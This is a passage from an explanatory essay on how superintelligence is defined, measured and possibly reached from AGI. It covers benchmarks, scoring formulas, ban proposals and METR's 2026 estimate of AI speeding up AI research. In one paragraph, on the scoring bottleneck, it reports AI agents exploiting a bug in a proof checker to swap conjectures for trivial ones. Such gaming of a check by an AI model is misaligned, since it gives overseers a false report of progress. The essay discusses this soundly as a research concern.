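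OpenAI made AGI its goal in its 2018 charter and added superintelligence later. In 2023, its leaders described superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the company knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood and was turning its aim "beyond that, to superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

| Company | Meaning of "superintelligence" | How it relates to AGI |
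|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Undefined in 2024; in 2025, a very fast learner that can train for many jobs | Replaces it as the goal |
| Meta | A personal assistant, or a mind far above ours in every field | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Very advanced AI, mostly for particular domains, under human control | An alternative to an unbounded general system |
| OpenAI | AI dramatically more capable than AGI | Comes after it |

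None of the four companies claims in these statements that AGI requires ASI. OpenAI puts AGI first, and Safe Superintelligence leaves AGI out. The companies want superintelligence because they think it would be more valuable. Altman, for example, expected superintelligent tools to speed up scientific discovery well beyond what people could do on their own.

Kelly thought such hopes exaggerated what thinking can do, a mistake he called "thinkism". He argued that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading everything published. Experiments on living things take months or years, and even physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Kelly accepted that a very intelligent AI would speed up science. But if experiments limit progress, ASI would be more useful in mathematics than in medicine, and its advantage over a good AGI would also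 be greater in mathematics.

### The renaming of AI

In September 2026, US President Donald Trump gave the word "superintelligence" a much wider meaning. He told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A week later he signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" (White House, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*).

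The stated reason was that the best current systems do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence. But the order defines super intelligence by referring to the existing legal definition of AI, which Giella explains covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. A program that suggests films would qualify. The definition doesn't require a system to do all human thinking, or to do any of it better than people. According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the order changes only the name until Congress acts, and it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a law defining the term.

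Tewari (2026) objects in *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb* that superintelligence is a hypothetical level of ability, not a field of research. Tewari, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, cites Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, who compared renaming AI "superintelligence" to renaming biology "eternal life technologies". Russell doubted that the new name would catch on, but said that if it did, the word would stop meaning anything, "because AI systems are not superhuman in all relevant dimensions".

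Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, sees "superintelligence" as the latest in a series of increasingly grand terms. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that AI "wasn't enough, so they started talking about AGI", and that superintelligence came next. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that the terms people use for AI systems distort their understanding and misdirect public concern.

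One defence of the new name is that a field's name doesn't have to be accurate. Tewari recounts that Arthur Samuel, an early AI researcher, also worried that "artificial" suggested something phony, and that John McCarthy, who introduced the term "artificial intelligence", later thought "machine intelligence" would have been better. The name survived anyway, and Allen Newell, another founder of the field, predicted that the name would "grow to become exactly what its field comes to mean". "Super intelligence" could also take its meaning from the field it names.

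But "superintelligence" already had a meaning, and some political proposals depend on it. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. If Congress used the order's definition, the ban would cover the program that suggests films. Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would reserve the term for large language models close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence". California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence".

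Federal agencies have mostly complied, but Giella found both terms on their websites. The State Department calls its Pax Silica programme a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down the page. People who want to discuss ASI with US officials now have to explain which meaning they intend.

### The case against making ASI a goal

Others accept that ASI is a meaningful target but think nobody should aim at it yet, mainly because they doubt people could control it. Wang gives this warning from inside a company that is trying to build superintelligence. If people can't control a mind that far above them, its extra ability doesn't benefit whoever builds it.

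The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until the public strongly supports building it and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

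The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition in requiring a large margin over humans on nearly all tasks, and it specifies that the comparison is with all humans. This wording would still allow developers to build AlphaFold, Suleyman's medical systems, and even an AGI that matched experts in every field without significantly outperforming them. It is less clear whether the wording covers SAI. A system that could learn to outperform people at anything, but had so far learned only to fold proteins, would not yet outperform anyone at most tasks. Regulators would have to decide whether "can" includes tasks that a system could soon learn but has not yet learned.

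Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* goes further and opposes building full AGI. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. AI with only one or two of these can still be very useful. A protein-folding program is highly intelligent at its task but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can do little besides drive. Aguirre would limit the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI, and encourage them to build controllable tools instead.

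People who want superhuman specialists could accept most of this. If the aim is better medicine and materials, Aguirre's tools and Microsoft's domain-specific systems would provide much of it without a machine that does everything. The success of general models is a problem for this plan, though, because breadth can make a system better at each task, as it did for medical questions and robots. In such cases, developers who stay narrow avoid some risk but also lose some performance.

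They may also fear losing to rivals. Trump told the UN that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Competition is a strong argument against one company or country stopping alone, but a weaker one against a prohibition that applies to everyone, which the October statement asks for. Such a prohibition would, however, need the United States and China to cooperate.

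In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, a compromise between aiming at ASI and refusing to build it. Their proposal restricts superiority but not coverage, while Microsoft's plan mostly restricts coverage and sets no limit on how good a medical system may become. OpenAI's plan would still let companies build a machine somewhat better than people at everything, which is already ASI by the hobbyist definition. The October statement would delay a significantly better machine until scientists and the public agreed to it, and Aguirre would have developers stop before full AGI.

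## How "all modes" and "better" could be tested

A ban on superintelligence, or a limit on how far AI may exceed people, works only if somebody can tell when a machine has reached that point. Applying the hobbyist definition requires a list of the modes in "every mode of human thought" and a way to judge whether a machine is "better" than people in each of them. Researchers have borrowed tests from psychology, defined intelligence mathematically without referring to people, and proposed contests between machines and teams of experts.

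### Ten abilities from human testing

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, has the most developed list, which comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well, since each group suggests an underlying ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

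Hendrycks's team chose ten areas, gave each 10 percent of the marks, and defined AGI as a score of 100 percent, the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult. They scored two OpenAI models.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a dropped bottle | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
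| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around limited flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and don't invent facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way out of a maze | 0% | 4% |
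| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms match | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy text against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from storing new memories. In August 2026 the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores for only these two models, so GPT-5's 57 percent describes the AI of 2025. The team has published no comparable figure for today's systems.

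Tests written for people can mislead when a machine takes them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that intelligence tests rely on the test-taker not being a collection of programs written to answer their questions. Someone who does well on a page of number puzzles can usually reason about other things too, because human abilities are correlated. A machine's abilities may not be, so testers can't infer as much from a small sample of tasks.

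Hendrycks's team guards against this by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Graders can reword a question or write a new one, and success on a single dataset doesn't prove that a system can do the task. But this freedom gives graders more to disagree about. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the team left other choices open as well. The team doesn't control the CHC theory, but it still had to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, weight the areas and add up the results.

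Graders also have to decide whether a machine may use tools. A model that can't store memories can reread a long record of its work, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. *A Definition of AGI* calls these "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools and give the people in the comparison the same tools. That seems fairer if the question is whether AI outperforms people, who also keep notes and look things up. But if everyone can search the web, a test of memory for historical events would measure how well they search instead.

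### Whether the list is complete

The ten areas leave out movement and touch because the team wanted to measure the mind, not the body it controls. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the marks. A machine with perfect results in reasoning, language, vision and mathematics but no sensorimotor ability would get 50 percent on that scale, while having no body would barely lower its score in *A Definition of AGI*. A surgeon's or dancer's skill surely involves some thinking, so a complete list should include at least the planning and control of movement.

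Social ability and emotion make up only a small part of the score. The team counts empathy as part of common sense and recognising facial expressions as part of vision. Working out what other people know or believe is worth 2 percent. A machine that couldn't do this at all could still score 98 percent, but few people would say it had every human mode of thought.

Burnell and colleagues also have ten items, but the two lists overlap mainly in perception, reasoning and memory. Theirs has separate items for social cognition, attention and metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking), but not for mathematics. They measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the ten areas of *A Definition of AGI* to two: reasoning about new problems and acquired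 knowledge. Earlier psychologists proposed anything from a single general ability to 150 separate ones.

The idea of "all modes" can still be meaningful when people disagree about how many modes there are. Two lists can divide the same abilities differently, and a machine that beats people at all of those abilities wins on both lists. The serious problem is when a list omits an ability altogether, as one of these lists omits movement.

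No list of tasks can cover consciousness. Burnell and colleagues include the ability to generate thoughts but admit that it may be impossible to evaluate. The HTM Forum member who believed that AGI needs feelings would not accept success at any number of tasks as proof. But it is hard to see what being "better" than humans at feeling would mean. If ASI is defined by ability, it is reasonable to count only the modes that affect what a mind can do.

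### The ceiling on human tests

GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so the AI system that produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, one of the results Genewein and colleagues list, could not have scored higher. A machine that is slightly better than an educated adult could get the same score, 100 percent in all ten areas, as one that is better than everyone who has ever lived. A test for AGI doesn't need to distinguish between them, but a test for superintelligence would. The paper defines superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words, and offers no test for it.

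Burnell and colleagues measure the percentage of a human sample that a machine outperforms, so the highest standard their test can set is the best person in the sample. They note that it is hard to estimate how uncertain that maximum is. The maximum is also well below the human limit. If testers picked 1,000 people at random from a population of a billion, about a million people would be better than the best of the sample, and a machine could outperform everyone tested while still being worse than those million.

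A test for ASI therefore needs tasks that the best humans haven't mastered, and a score that keeps rising after a machine passes them. Chess ratings work this way, and so does text compression, measured by the number of bits a computer needs to store each character. A program that predicts text well can compress it more. *Universal Intelligence* describes a compression test in which the best programs of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English and people could manage about one. Large language models have since done better than one bit but still fail at some ordinary tasks, so a score with no upper limit can still measure only one ability.

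### The Legg–Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on people at all. They started with a sentence that defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent. It takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action. It can be a program or a person pressing buttons.
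- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It responds to each action with something for the agent to observe and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Rewards in every environment add up to at most 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
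- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, guessing one is right only 18 percent of the time, and guessing two is right 81 percent. An agent that notices the bias and changes its guess collects more reward, so it has a higher V.

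The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer because it follows from the simpler rule.

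The score needs no list of human modes because it measures only what the agent achieves. Memory, language, reasoning and even abilities that no human has all count if they help the agent collect reward. The score also separates general ability from skill at one task. Legg and Hutter observe that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Chess with different rules is another environment, so Deep Blue would score low.

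*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes Legg and Hutter's sentence as among the closest that researchers have come to a consensus. Their formula is much less useful in practice because nobody can calculate K(μ) in general. Finding the shortest program means checking all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no method can always identify which ones will. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls the formula a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Testers can instead estimate the score by trying an agent on a random sample of environments, as Legg and Hutter suggested.

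Even an exact score would depend partly on the programming language. Switching languages can change the length of an environment's shortest program by up to some fixed number of bits. If that number is 20, the environment's weight can change by a factor of about a million, which can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expected the choice of language to matter little for very intelligent machines, as long as the language was simple, but admitted they had no elegant solution.

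A bigger problem for the definition of ASI is that the Legg–Hutter score is an average that gives simple environments the most weight. A dinner party, with all its guests and their histories, would take an enormous number of bits to describe, so judging how guests will take a remark adds almost nothing to the score. A machine could therefore score higher than any human and still be worse than most people at social judgement. The score measures general intelligence in a clear sense, but not whether a machine is better than humans in every human mode of thought.

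Testers could make the score more relevant by using fewer environments. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the formula still works with a narrower set, and Genewein and colleagues suggest using tasks of current or future human interest. Someone would then have to decide which tasks interest humans, and that is close to the original problem of listing the modes.

Genewein and colleagues use the score mainly to think about AGI and ASI. Simple agents that react only to what they have just observed are at the bottom of the scale. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score, and real machines can only approach it. AGI and ASI are regions in between, with no exact border.

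This scale is a sensible way to describe gradual progress, and it explains how a machine can be far above AGI without being close to any limit. But it doesn't mark human levels, so Genewein and colleagues still locate AGI and ASI by comparison with the median person and with large groups of experts. They also warn that a machine's abilities can stay uneven as its overall score rises.

### Margins over teams of experts

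Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, uses comparison with people as the test. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilizations by how much energy they could use. Chojecki ranks AI systems from fixed automation at level 0 to full AGI at level 4, with superintelligence at level 5.

To reach level 5, a machine must compete with teams of human experts on many families of tasks, under the same conditions. Its margin in a family is its average quality minus the experts' average, divided by the standard error of that difference. The standard error is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The machine is superhuman in a family if its margin reaches a threshold, which Chojecki suggests setting at 2. Superintelligence requires coverage, the share of families where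 the machine is superhuman, to be at least 95 percent.

Suppose a machine and a team of programmers each do 100 coding tasks, with quality graded from 0 to 1. The machine averages 0.82 and the programmers 0.80, and the differences between their scores on each task have a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.01. The machine's lead of 0.02 is twice that, so the margin is 2 and the machine passes. With the same averages on only 25 tasks, the margin would be 1 and it would fail. With 10,000 tasks, it could pass with a lead of 0.002.

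Chojecki's margin therefore measures how sure we can be that a machine is ahead of the experts, not how far ahead it is. That is enough for the hobbyist definition, under which any lead counts, but not for Bostrom's, which requires a large one. The DeepMind standard specifies a large lead, since an ASI must outdo tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time, but nobody could afford to run that contest for even one problem.

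The scale is also unclear about whether a machine has to win everywhere. The formal condition requires coverage of at least 95 percent, but it also requires the machine to reach the threshold in every family, which would make coverage 100 percent. Chojecki acknowledges this and says the 95 percent is there as a reminder. The choice matters because test results vary randomly. A machine that is truly ahead of the experts by four standard errors in each of 100 families will still miss the threshold of 2 in any one family about 2.3 percent of the time. If the results are independent, it has only a 10 percent chance of passing in all 100 families, but a 97 percent chance of passing in at least 95.

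A strict test of "every mode" will therefore reject many machines that deserve to pass, and the problem gets worse as the list gets longer. More tasks in each family would help. The alternative, "virtually every mode", is much easier to test, but a machine that really is bad at a few things could pass.

Chojecki also requires a level 5 system to do its work cheaply, keep adding new tools and improve itself without its returns falling off much. These conditions are separate from outperforming people at thinking, so a machine that beat the experts at everything but never improved itself would fail level 5 while meeting the hobbyist definition. Chojecki illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments, so it has no real results so far.

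The contest also needs someone who can grade the work. Computers can check a proof or run a program, but social judgement usually needs human graders, and a machine with better judgement than the graders would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Testers could instead look at results, such as whether a negotiation succeeded or whether two people the machine had paired worked well together. Such tests are slow and affected by luck, but they don't limit the machine's score to the graders' level.

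### One machine with several scores

People who agree on the list of modes and the tests still have to combine the results. A machine tested in five modes, where the median person scores 100 in each, might score 300 in mathematics, 160 in language, 110 in social judgement, 60 in spatial skill and 40 in long-term memory.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by five | 134 |
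| Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the fifth root | 105 |
| Harmonic mean | Divide five by the sum of 1/score | 83 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 40 |
| Coverage | Count the modes above 100 | 3 of 5 |

The same test scores give different results depending on how they are combined. The machine is well above the median person by the arithmetic mean, slightly above by the geometric mean, and below by the harmonic mean. Its minimum score of 40 shows that it is far from having every human ability.

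*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) found the same problem in the published results for GPT-5. GPT-5's arithmetic mean was 58 percent by Fourati's count, its geometric mean 16 percent and its harmonic mean zero. Fourati argues that a general intelligence must be at least adequate at everything, because a serious weakness in memory or reasoning limits everything else a system does. The paper therefore averages the results of many averaging rules, from lenient to strict, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 percent and GPT-4 7 percent.

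The argument about weaknesses is good, and *A Definition of AGI* also makes it, warning that a system with 90 percent overall but no lasting memory would have a kind of amnesia. Fourati's numbers are less convincing. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, and a geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati got 16 percent by replacing the zero with one in a million. One in a thousand would have given about 31 percent, and one in a billion about 8 percent. Fourati also notes that 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of reasoning puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent. But scores on a puzzle test depend on how hard the puzzles are, so the match is weak evidence.

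Averages also depend on how finely the list divides thinking. Suppose testers split mathematics into algebra, geometry and calculus, and the example machine scores 300 in each. Its geometric mean rises from 105 to 142. If they instead leave mathematics whole and split long-term memory into three parts, and the machine scores 40 in each, its geometric mean falls to 80. The same machine is then well above the median person on one list and well below on the other, although its minimum score is 40 on both.

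The scores also depend on the choice of unit. Being three times as good as the median person at mathematics could mean solving three times as many problems, or solving the same problems in a third of the time, and a different unit could turn the score of 300 into 120 or 3,000. That would change all three means but not the minimum, as long as the mathematics score stayed above 40.

The hobbyist definition avoids most of this because it needs neither an average nor the single scale of intelligence that Kelly objected to. Testers only have to find out whether the machine or a person is better in each mode. The example machine is not an ASI by this rule because an ordinary person beats it in two modes. It isn't one by Bostrom's definition either, because three modes out of five is not "virtually all".

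### What would settle the matter

People who disagree about whether ASI is measurable could agree before testing on the modes, the humans to compare with, the size of lead required and how many modes a machine may lose and still count as ASI. They could then test the same machines on both lists of ten abilities described above, using tasks hard enough to avoid a ceiling on scores. If a machine beat people at everything on one list but not on the other, "every mode of human thought" would not yet be clear enough. If results on the two lists kept agreeing, the choice of list would matter much less than it seems to now.

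Testers could also check the lists against real work. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need evidence of how each ability relates to what a system can do in practice. If a machine beat people on every item but couldn't do a job that most people can learn, for reasons other than lacking a body or permission, the list would be missing something that researchers could then identify and add.

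No finite set of tests can prove that a machine is better than people at every kind of thinking, but one good counterexample can disprove the claim. A company that claimed to have built an ASI could publish its tests and invite anyone to find a kind of thinking at which people still do better. Its claim would become more believable the longer capable people tried and failed.

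## Whether AGI leads to superintelligence without anyone aiming at it

AGI may lead to ASI even if building AGI doesn't require ASI. People could use the first human-level machines to design better ones, or run so many that together they outperform any organisation. A company that wanted only AGI would then have to prevent ASI from following. If AGI doesn't lead to ASI by itself, ASI will need its own research effort, and the company can avoid it by not starting one.

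### Good's argument and Chalmers's three premises

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design a better one, which could then do the same, so he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument covers how a superintelligence might improve further, but not how AGI would become one.

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing steps in *The Singularity* (2010), which distinguishes three levels of intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The lowest level is roughly AGI, if the bar for AGI is the median human, and the highest is superintelligence. Chalmers's premises are that there will be AI (equivalence), that AI will lead to AI+ (extension), and that AI+ will lead to AI++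 (amplification). He allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step.

Chalmers defends the equivalence premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. Several well-known critics of AI deny this premise. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could reproduce human thinking. John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a perfect simulation might have no mind. Chalmers replies that AI doesn't have to be an ordinary computer, and that a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. Anyone who asks what AGI would lead to has already granted the equivalence premise.

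The extension premise matters most for AGI. Chalmers argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can improve, and that improving the method will take the AI past the human level. Some methods may not allow this. For example, engineers might simulate a brain that thinks as well as the original without learning how to make it think better. But developers can improve the training of today's AI with more computing power and better algorithms, and nothing in that process limits the AI to the level of the average person. The Code Project member who doubted that lions could build anything far beyond a lion was denying this premise. AlphaZero is a counterexample to that doubt in one narrow field, since it surpassed every human chess player without learning from any of them.

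An AI+ even slightly better than everyone at every mode of thought would already be an ASI by the hobbyist definition. The amplification premise is needed only if ASI is defined by a large margin, as in Bostrom's definition. Chalmers supports this premise with a version of Good's reasoning. A machine better than people at designing machines can design a better machine than people can. People designed that machine, so it can design one better than itself.

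That works for one round, but a long series of improvements can add up to very little. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the successor manages 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, yet none is more than about 21 percent better than the first. Chalmers assumes that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence, and people who doubt the intelligence explosion mostly doubt this assumption.

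Others object to the argument's terms. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers would not define the three levels or give reasons for the premises. Chalmers's published paper does both. But its definitions assume that intelligence is a quantity that people can compare between systems. Kelly denied this, and Chalmers admits that the argument as stated depends on it.

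### How much harder each round gets

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks believers in superintelligence have assumed the hardest part. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he writes that when he presses them to explain how such a machine will come about, almost all answer that people need only make an AI slightly smarter than themselves, which will make a smarter one, and so on. He calls this "a rhetorical sleight-of-hand" and compares it to lecturing a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without being able to say how anyone would clone one.

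Newport also wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much more than simple demonstrations, which is no longer true. The logical objection doesn't depend on that claim. To see why the objection matters, suppose AI does all AI research, each round of improvement doubles the speed of that research, and the first round takes a year. If the second round needs the same amount of work, it takes six months. If it needs twice as much, it takes another year, and if it needs three times as much, it takes 18 months.

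| Work in each round, compared with the round before | Length of second round | Length of tenth round | Total for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 months | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 27 days | 3.8 years |
| Twice as much | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 2.5 times as much | 15 months | 7.5 years | 33 years |
| 3 times as much | 18 months | 38 years | 113 years |

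In every row, research is about 1,000 times as fast after ten rounds, but the time this takes ranges from two years to more than a century. If the work less than doubles each round, the rounds keep getting shorter, and in theory an infinite number of them would fit into a few years. If it more than doubles, progress continues, but each round takes longer than the last. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a process like the top row, with computing speed doubling after two years, then one year, then six months.

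No real process could keep up the pace in the top row for long. If training and testing a new model took at least three months however fast the researchers thought, the rounds would stop getting shorter after the third, and ten rounds would take three and a half years instead of two. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions like this to flatten any such curve eventually, but they don't know at what level of ability.

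The history of computer chips gives a rough idea of how quickly research gets harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the regular doubling known as Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. There were roughly twenty doublings in between, so each needed about 15 percent more research than the last, which is far below the dividing line. Chip progress would have kept accelerating if each doubling had also doubled the speed of chip research. That didn't happen because people still had to do most of the thinking, and most of the production still took place in factories. AI research may get harder at a different rate from chip research.

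The calculation also covers only the speed of research. A machine that became 1,000 times as fast at improving AI might still judge a dinner-table remark no better than before. It would reach ASI only if the improvements spread to the other modes of thought or somebody directed the research towards them.

A safety researcher replied to Newport in the comments that superintelligence doesn't need the loop, because the brain works by algorithms and chips could run those algorithms much faster and in many more copies. Another commenter answered that a physical process can still be too hard to copy, and that by the same reasoning mind-reading ought to be possible too. This is a fair reason to doubt that people will build AGI, but if they do, the researcher is right that speed and copies offer another way to some kinds of superintelligence.

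### Four routes and seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could run in parallel and speed each other up.

Scaling is the most predictable route. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on it about 2.5-fold, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplied together, these give about 11-fold annual growth in "effective compute", which the researchers round down to tenfold. They don't know how much each tenfold increase improves ability. In some problems, the number of possibilities grows so fast that a thousand times more computing power hardly helps.

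A second route is a new kind of AI, such as a network trained by trial and error from the start, or one that runs on chips that work more like neurons. Researchers may look harder for one if scaling stops working, but nobody can forecast what they will find.

Many AGIs could also become superintelligent as a group, just as a research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. An AGI chief executive could talk to every employee, so an automated company would need fewer layers of management. People might design such a group, or it might grow out of a market in which AI systems buy and sell each other's services. Human groups do well partly because their members differ, so it isn't clear how much working together would help copies of one model.

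The fourth route is recursive self-improvement, which can take several forms. AI can write better code or design better chips for the next generation. It can produce good work that developers use as training data, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. Groups of AI systems can specialise and use the resources they save to run more systems. Developers already use weak versions of the first two forms.

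These routes differ in how much they depend on someone aiming at ASI. A company that sells AGI services will run more copies as demand grows, and a market of AI systems needs no plan. Finding a new kind of AI probably requires a deliberate search. Recursive self-improvement requires someone to put AI to work on improving AI, but they may only want cheaper or more reliable products.

All four routes face bottlenecks, of which Genewein and colleagues list seven:

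- High-quality human text may run out this decade. Models trained carelessly on their own output get worse, though simulations and carefully selected AI output could replace some of the text.
- Spending, energy use and chip production may not be able to keep growing as fast as scaling requires.
- Neural networks may turn out to be the wrong approach, in which case they might not reach even AGI.
- Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. At tenfold growth in effective compute, however, people could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year at the same cost.
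- AI may be unable to form new concepts, because it learned its concepts from people.
- Developers may have no good way to score general ability above the human level, so they couldn't tell which changes were improvements.
- Governments, companies or the public may decide to slow AI down.

To illustrate how AI might be unable to invent new concepts, the researchers imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity without calculus or a concept of gravity. If AI has this limit, it would have to test new concepts against the physical world, and progress might slow to the pace of experiments, though many fast copies could still be superintelligent as a group.

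The scoring problem has already appeared in practice. In one study, AI agents had to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures. One found a bug in the automated checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. A self-improving system that exploited its tests like this could report large gains without becoming more capable.

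Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know which of these will stop progress and which will only slow it. Even slowing it may matter, because a modest increase in the work each round takes can turn four years into thirty.

### AI speeding up AI research

Until recently, people argued about this without much data. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane wrote in 2025 that Good's intelligence explosion was still theoretical and that nobody could observe AI improving itself autonomously. The best evidence since then is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. Anthropic makes the Claude models.

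Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

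The main measurement, a combined score on many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

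Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the unreleased models make the acceleration clear, while someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's own public account was more cautious. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same report.

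Doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Training compute didn't grow faster, so the whole acceleration must have come from better algorithms, arriving roughly two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of researchers' work, so two to three times the output needs four to nine times the work. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that the acceleration required about ten times as much work in the same time.

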